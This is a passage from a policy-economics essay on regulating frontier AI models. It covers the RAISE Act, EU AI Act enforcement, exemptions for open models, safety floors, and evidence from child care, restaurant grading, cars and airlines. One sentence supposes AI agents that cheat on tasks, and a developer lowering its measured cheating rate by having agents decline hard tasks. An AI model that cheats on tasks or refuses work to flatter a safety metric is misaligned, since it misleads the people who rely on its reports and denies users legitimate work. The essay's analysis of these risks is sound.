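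New York's RAISE Act is similar to California's law. *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047*, a MultiState article published before either bill became law, describes both as applying only to large developers of frontier models. The version that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 would have barred developers from deploying a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. This would have been a kind of safety floor, set in words rather than numbers. Before signing the bill in December 2025, the governor negotiated amendments to bring it closer to California's law. The act is due to take effect on January 1, 2027, with penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

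The federal government has tried to override such laws. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to drop a proposed ban on state AI regulation. In a December 2025 executive order, President Trump directed the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and called for federal legislation to replace them. An executive order can't repeal a state law by itself, so a lasting override needs a court ruling or an act of Congress. An override's effect on safety would depend on whether Congress replaced the state standards with a federal one.

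| Rule | Does it set a level of safety? | Which models does it cover? | Who enforces it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, basic duties | No, mostly disclosure | General-purpose models, with less paperwork for qualifying open ones | The AI Office |
| EU AI Act, systemic-risk duties | Requires developers to reduce risk, but sets no numerical level | The most capable models, open or closed | The AI Office |
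| California's SB 53 | No, large developers set their own | Frontier models, open or closed | The state's attorney general |
| New York's RAISE Act | No, large developers set their own | Frontier models of large developers | The state's attorney general, from 2027 |

These laws probably cause little movement from closed to open models, because most of their requirements are fixed costs. Writing a framework or a summary of training data doesn't make a chatbot refuse more requests. Duties to reduce systemic risk could cause more movement if developers respond by screening more requests or limiting what their models will do.

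### Which models escape in practice

The EU's open-source exemption is narrow, so most exempt models are exempt because of limits on what any law can reach. Altered models are the clearest example. The European Commission treats a person who modifies a model as its developer only if the changes use more than a third of the computing power that trained the original. Someone could use almost 10²⁵ FLOP to change a model trained with 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP without taking on a developer's duties, and removing safeguards takes far less. Most publishers of altered models are probably also too small to need a framework under SB 53.

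Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, reports that the EU's powers apply to any company that offers a general-purpose model in the EU, wherever it is based. But the threat of losing a market matters only to a developer that earns something there. A company with €1 billion of European sales has a strong reason to comply, while one that gives its model away and has no European customers loses little by withdrawing, and Europeans can keep using the copies they already have.

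A regulator also has to find out about violations. In *Brussels responds to explosion of AI risks with a new team*, McNeil (2026) put the EU's new enforcement team at 38 people in July 2026. The AI Office started quickly, sending its first formal requests to developers on August 24, with extra questions for those whose models pose systemic risk (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*).

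National regulators have been slower. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), a Chinese news article, reports that by March 2026 only eight member states had named their point of contact to the Commission, although the deadline was August 2025. It also quotes Brando Benifei, who helped steer the AI Act through the European Parliament, complaining that the EU had learned of the Hugging Face break-in from a company's blog post.

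A large fine deters little if violations are hard to detect. Suppose a developer could save 0.5% of its turnover by skipping a required safeguard, and the fine is 3%. Breaking the rule is profitable unless the chance of being caught is more than one in six. *Both Eyes Open* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2023) studies companies that behave safely only when they see that regulators are good at detecting violations. If a government pays private regulators only for the violations they catch, good detection leaves them with fewer violations to be paid for, so they stop investing in better methods. Bova and colleagues recommend paying them unless they miss a violation they should have found.

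### How an exemption can change what developers release

An exemption for open models gives developers a reason to open models they would otherwise keep closed. *A Formal Model of the Economic Impacts of AI Openness Regulation* (Qiu, Laufer and colleagues, 2025) places models on a scale from 0 (fully closed) to 1 (fully open). The regulator sets the threshold above which a model counts as open, and developers whose models fall below it pay a regulatory cost. A developer that opens its model loses customer fees, but adapters can improve the model more easily and the developer may gain a better reputation.

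For example, under their formulas, a strong model might earn its developer 49 if closed, before any regulatory cost. The developer would earn 13 if it opened the model to 0.3 on the scale, and would lose 12 at 0.5. These figures fix the developer's share of revenue from a closed model at half, but in the full analysis the firms bargain over that share.

| Cost of regulation for a closed model | Model counts as open at 0.3 | Model counts as open at 0.5 |
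|---|---|---|
| 20 | Stays closed and earns 29 | Stays closed and earns 29 |
| 40 | Opens to 0.3 and earns 13 | Stays closed and earns 9 |
| 60 | Opens to 0.3 and earns 13 | Developer withdraws it |

A developer that opens its model has no reason to publish more than the definition of openness requires, which may be only the weights. Qiu and colleagues find that developers of high-performing models lose the most by opening them, so they tend to accept the regulatory cost instead. Opening a weak model can leave both the developer and whoever adapts it better off.

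Qiu and colleagues treat openness as a benefit and leave out its safety risks. Those risks matter if open models are exempt from a strict safety floor, because staying closed is then expensive. A developer that opens its model to avoid this expense can no longer maintain the model's safeguards, so the exemption increases the supply of models that the floor can't cover. The EU's exemption gives developers much less reason to open their models, because it saves them only some paperwork and is not available for the most capable models.

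Requiring openness can also backfire. Xu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *The Economics of AI Foundation Models*, consider an established developer that expects a new rival. If the developer benefits greatly from adapters' growing experience with its model, it keeps its fee low to attract them. A rule forcing it to be fully open helps the rival learn from the model, so the developer may stop trying to keep adapters and charge a high fee while it can.

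Xu and colleagues find that such a rule can leave consumers worse off. Suppose an adapter earns $10 per unit of use, and the rule leads the developer to raise its openness from 0.8 to 1 and its fee from $2 to $5. Under their cost formula, an adapter that considers only its current profit then does 31% less work on its product.

Open models would probably remain available without an exemption. *Why Open Source* (Mladenovic, Courville and Gidel, 2026) analyses a race in which each developer cares about its position relative to its best rival. A developer opens its model if outside contributors help it more than the release helps that rival. Say a follower is 40 points behind the leader. If it opens its model, it gains 5 points from contributors and the leader gains 2, so the gap narrows to 37. If the leader opens its own model, it might gain 5 points but give the follower 10. So only the follower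 has a reason to open its model. If it catches up and closes its next model, other developers behind it still have a reason to open theirs.

Developers also seem to expect most of the benefit of opening a model to come later. In *Competing for the Future of AI*, Jamison and Yu (2026) use data from Hugging Face to estimate that the immediate benefits of openness cover less than half its immediate costs. They attribute the rest of the benefit to what developers learn from people who build on their models, which helps them improve the next generation. A modest saving on paperwork is therefore unlikely to decide whether a developer opens a model.

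### Ways to narrow the gap

Users can supply some of the safety that an open model lacks at release. Mladenovic and colleagues cite the argument that publishing code lets outsiders find more security flaws. Jamison and Yu note that users of open software can also fix problems themselves. In the constructed example, outside work would offset all the damage done by a floor of 0.7 if it raised the open model's safety from 0.1 to about 0.125. But a fix helps only people who install it, and access to the weights also helps people who want to remove safeguards.

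A floor on hosts would reach many people who use open models without running them on their own machines. Suppose 100 people use an open model that scores 2 out of 10 for safety, 70 of them through a host. A rule makes hosts add filters that raise the score to 5, and 20 of the 70 respond by running the original model themselves. Average safety still rises from 2 to 3.5, because the 20 who left have the same model as before. If they switched to an altered version that scores 1, the average would be 3.3. Avoidance does less damage when a floor applies to the least safe products, because the people who avoid it were using a product with little safety to begin with.

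Rules on uses can apply whether the underlying model is open or closed. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) reports that, from December 2, 2026, the EU bans AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material, or sexually explicit content without the consent of the people shown. Unlike the duties for general-purpose models, the ban sets a clear minimum for one kind of harm to third parties. The AI Office enforces it for systems made by the underlying model's developer and systems built into the largest online platforms, while national authorities handle most others. Regulators can find services with many users fairly easily, but it is harder for them to find someone who runs an altered model at home.

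A government can also base a floor on capability, as the EU and California do when they use computing power to decide which models need the most scrutiny. Weak open models then stay cheap to release, and the strongest get no exemption. But computing power is an imperfect measure of capability. If better methods halved the computing power needed for a given capability every year, matching a model that takes 10²⁵ FLOP today would take a tenth of that in a little over three years, and the new model would fall below the EU's threshold. The EU can lower its threshold or apply the stricter rules to individual models below it.

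An open model has to meet such a floor before release, and the test would have to include attempts to remove its safeguards. Otherwise, a model could pass even if it refuses dangerous requests only until someone retrains it.

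## What floors and public grades did in other industries

No government has had a safety floor for AI models long enough for anyone to measure its effect on average safety, but other industries have decades of evidence. Child care shows what happens when some sellers leave, restaurants show what public grades add, cars show how users respond to safer products, and airlines show what happens when new competitors can enter freely.

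### Child care and the sellers that leave

US states limit how many children one adult may look after in a child care centre, and many set educational requirements for the centre's director. Hotz and Xiao (2011), in *The Impact of Regulations on the Supply and Quality of Care in Child Care Markets*, used census data from 1987, 1992 and 1997 to track local child care markets as states changed these rules. They compared each state with itself over time, because states that choose strict rules may differ from others in many ways.

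Lowering the maximum number of infants per adult by one cut the number of childcare centres by about a tenth. Requiring one more year of education for directors cut it by 3% to 4%. Poorer areas lost the most centres, while quality rose mainly in richer areas.

A childcare centre with 12 infants needs three adults if each may look after four, but four adults if each may look after only three, so its wage bill for infant care rises by a third. Parents in a rich suburb may pay the difference, while parents in a poor town may not be able to. The same state rule can therefore improve quality in the suburb and drive centres out of the town.

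The effect of child care regulation on children also depends on where they go if they leave regulated care. Currie and Hotz (2004) used a national survey and death records in *Accidents Will Happen?* and found that requiring child care directors to have more education reduced accidental injuries. But the requirement also pushed some children out of regulated care, and those children faced a higher risk of injury.

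This is the problem of exempt supply, measured in injuries rather than safety scores. Suppose a rule lowers the yearly injury rate in childcare centres from 10 per 1,000 children to 8, while the rate in unregulated care is 16. The rule prevents two injuries for every 1,000 children who stay in the centres and causes six for every 1,000 who move to unregulated care, so total injuries rise if more than a quarter of the children move.

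AI users have an unregulated alternative too, in open models, and its use can grow much faster. A neighbour who minds children at home can take only a few more, but any number of people can download an open model. But AI users can usually switch to another developer's service wherever they live, while parents may have no substitute when a child care centre closes, because each centre serves one neighbourhood.

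### Restaurant grades and what customers can see

In November 1997, a Los Angeles television station broadcast hidden-camera footage of dirty restaurant kitchens. Two months later, the county began issuing a grade card after every hygiene inspection. A score of 90 to 100 earned an A, 80 to 89 a B, and 70 to 79 a C. Restaurants that scored below 70 received a card showing their score. Some cities required restaurants to display the card immediately, while others left the choice to the owner at first.

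The county already had a rule closing any restaurant that scored below 60 twice in a row, so the effect of the cards shows what public information adds to a minimum standard.

Jin and Leslie (2003), in *The Effect of Information on Product Quality*, matched inspection results from 1996 to 1998 with tax records for 13,544 restaurants. Before hygiene grade cards were introduced, a change in a restaurant's hygiene had no measurable effect on its revenue. Where display was compulsory, the cards raised revenue by 5.7% for restaurants with an A and by 0.7% for those with a B, and lowered it by 1% for those with a C. For an average restaurant, an A added nearly $15,000 a year.

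Hygiene scores also rose, by 4.4 points where display was compulsory and 3.3 points where it was optional, after adjusting for two changes in how inspectors calculated scores. The first change, in July 1997, added about eight points by itself, presumably with no improvement in hygiene. Anyone who compares AI safety scores from before and after a change in the test could mistake the effect of that change for an improvement in safety, and the error could be similarly large.

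Part of the 4.4-point increase may also have come from more lenient inspectors. After grade cards were introduced, an unusually large number of restaurants scored exactly 90, the minimum for an A. Some owners may have aimed no higher because a better score would not change their grade, but Jin and Leslie thought it more likely that inspectors were overlooking a violation to give an A to restaurants that would have scored just below 90.

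They therefore checked hospital records. In 1998, admissions for food-related digestive illness fell by 13.3% in Los Angeles County and rose by 3.2% in the rest of California. After further adjustments, they estimated that mandatory cards had reduced these admissions by about 20%.

This result became influential. *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading* (Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader, 2019) reports that nearly 30 jurisdictions around the world have since adopted restaurant grading. Officials or commentators cited the effect on illness in 61% of the policy debates the paper identified.

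Ho and colleagues at first assumed that the effect was real. While designing a randomised trial of grades in and around Seattle, they found that hospital admissions varied too erratically to detect even a 20% improvement. They then collected more years of data for California and found that Southern California had had one of the largest salmonella outbreaks in the state's history, which peaked around 1994. Cases were already falling when grading began, and they fell just as far in neighbouring Orange County, which had no grades.

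| Reported salmonella cases per 100,000 people | Los Angeles County | Orange County |
|---|---|---|
| 1994 | 25.2 | 24.8 |
| 1996 | 21.0 | 21.0 |
| 1997 | 20.0 | 20.3 |
| 1998 (Los Angeles introduces grades) | 16.1 | 12.0 |
| 1999 | 11.8 | 11.0 |

The original method produced an apparent effect in the rest of Southern California about as large as the one for Los Angeles, even though no county there introduced grades in those years. The method also assumed that, outside Los Angeles, food-related illnesses followed the same trend as other digestive illnesses, but one was falling and the other rising. When Ho and colleagues removed that assumption and compared Los Angeles with its neighbours, the effect disappeared.

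In a reply also called *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading*, Jin and Leslie (2019) argued that the fall was still pronounced compared with central and northern California. They agreed that it was not significant compared with the rest of Southern California, and suggested that the benefits of grading might have spread to nearby counties.

Handan-Nader and Ho (2019), in *Did Restaurant Hygiene Grading in Los Angeles Immediately Reduce Foodborne Illness*, found it implausible that the benefit of grading spread from Los Angeles restaurants to the rest of Southern California. The region covers more than 55,000 square miles, and inspectors visited each Los Angeles restaurant only once or twice a year. A benefit that spread outward should have appeared first in Los Angeles and gradually elsewhere, but the same method detected an equal drop in foodborne illness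 across the whole region in the first quarter of 1998.

The outbreak is the better explanation. Its main source appears to have been a single large egg ranch, and egg producers responded with salmonella testing, vaccination and stricter procedures. This supports setting rules for AI developers as well as adapters, because a fix at one supplier can protect the customers of every business it supplies.

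Nobody in this dispute has overturned the findings on revenue and hygiene scores. Grades changed where people ate and how restaurants scored, but there is little credible evidence that they prevented illness.

Where customers see a grade also matters. *Digitizing Disclosure* (2018) found that when the review site Yelp began showing San Francisco's restaurant hygiene scores, purchase intentions for low-scoring restaurants fell by 12% relative to others. An explicit warning on the worst restaurants reduced purchase intentions by a further 9%, and restaurants that received one warning became less likely to receive another.

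Public grades can do harm if sellers raise their grades by turning customers away. Ho and colleagues cite a 2003 study by Dranove and others that concluded public report cards on heart surgery made society worse off because of how hospitals selected patients. An AI developer could similarly lower its agents' cheating rate by having them decline difficult tasks, without making them more honest on the tasks they accept.

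Users know as little about the inside of an AI model as diners do about a restaurant's kitchen, so a marketplace that showed safety results beside prices might well change which models people choose. But a diner who ignores a bad grade risks their own health, so the Los Angeles results don't show that customers would respond to grades that measure how well a model protects other people.

### Cars and riskier use of safer products

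From the mid-1960s, US regulators required carmakers to fit seat belts, energy-absorbing steering columns and other safety equipment. Engineering studies implied that road deaths would have been 20% higher without this equipment. In *The Effects of Automobile Safety Regulation*, Peltzman (1975) argued that the rules had not reduced deaths.

Peltzman argued that many buyers would have chosen safer cars without a law, so the rules' effect was only the safety they added beyond that. He also argued that drivers who felt better protected took more risks. Data over time suggested that the rules had saved some people inside cars but led to more pedestrian deaths and more non-fatal accidents.

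Later studies found a smaller response from drivers. *Automobile Safety Regulation and Offsetting Behavior* (Crandall and Graham, 1984) concluded that the equipment had saved far more lives than were lost to riskier driving. *The Effects of Mandatory Seat Belt Laws on Driving Behavior and Traffic Fatalities* (Cohen and Einav, 2003) found that seat belt use in the United States reduced deaths by much less than the government had estimated, but it found no significant evidence that people who wore belts drove more carelessly. One possible reason for the smaller reduction is that the most reckless drivers are the last to start wearing belts.

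Peltzman's mechanism could still be strong for AI, because checking an agent's work takes effort. Suppose an agent's error rate falls from 4% to 2%, and users who used to catch three-quarters of its errors check less carefully and catch half. The share of tasks with an undetected error stays at 1%. The users save some time but are no safer, and any other people the errors affect don't benefit at all.

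Cars also give unusually clear evidence on whether people buy products for safety. White (2004), in *The "Arms Race" on American Roads*, noted that many families bought sport utility vehicles and light trucks because they expected better protection in a crash. These vehicles did protect them better, but for each fatal crash that their occupants avoided, at least 4.3 additional fatal crashes involved other people. For every million light trucks that replaced cars, between 34 and 93 more people outside the trucks died each year.

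Buyers paid for their own safety and made strangers less safe. The closest AI equivalent is an open model that someone runs at home for privacy, where its developer's safeguards don't apply.

Car regulators have two advantages that AI regulators can't expect to have. Police record almost every road death along with the vehicles involved, so researchers can check whether a rule worked. Cars also wear out, so a standard for new cars reaches nearly every car on the road within a couple of decades. A downloaded model will work as well in 20 years as it did on release, so people will stop using old open models only when they prefer newer ones.

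### Airlines, nursing homes and free entry

The race models predict that additional competitors can make each developer less careful. Airline deregulation in the United States was a rough test of this prediction. In 1978, Congress began to let airlines choose their own routes and fares and made it easier for new airlines to enter the market, while federal safety rules stayed in force. The accident rate continued to fall, although critics had expected airlines to save money on maintenance and training.

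*Transportation Safety in an Age of Deregulation* (1989), a collection of studies edited by the economists Leon Moses and Ian Savage, found no clear sign that deregulation had made flying more dangerous. But better aircraft and navigation could have hidden some harm from competition.

In *Profitability and Product Quality*, Rose (1990) studied 35 large US airlines between 1957 and 1986 and found that less profitable ones tended to have more accidents and other safety incidents, especially if they were small. Competition can therefore threaten safety by leaving some firms short of money, even if the industry as a whole grows safer.

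Panzar and Savage (2011), in *Does a Minimum Quality Standard Always Reduce the Price*, model how an unexpected rise in costs can lead some firms with good reputations to supply low quality at a high price until customers find out. They say this can happen in businesses such as truck lines and limousine services. When firms cheat in this way, a stricter minimum standard can either lower or raise the price of high quality.

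A government could limit the number of competitors to prevent financial pressure, but evidence from nursing homes is discouraging. Some US states have *certificate-of-need* laws, which require a health care provider to show that an area needs a new facility before opening one. *Certificate-Of-Need Regulation and Healthcare Service Quality* (Fayissa, Alsaif and colleagues, 2020) compared nursing homes across 48 states from 2012 to 2014. Survey scores from health professionals were about 18% to 24% lower in states with these laws.

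States that keep such laws may differ in other ways. The researchers used a statistical method meant to account for this, but it can't remove all doubt. Still, their result doesn't support the idea that protecting existing firms from competition leads them to spend more on quality.

Airline deregulation separated the decision about who may enter a market from the decision about how safe each seller must be, which AI policy often combines. A government can admit new AI developers and hold them to the same safety floor as the leaders. But airline safety rules were already well established when competition began, and regulators could inspect the aircraft and maintenance records. A crash is also public and kills the airline's own customers and crew, and investigators usually find the cause. By contrast, people harmed with the help of an AI model may never learn that one was involved.
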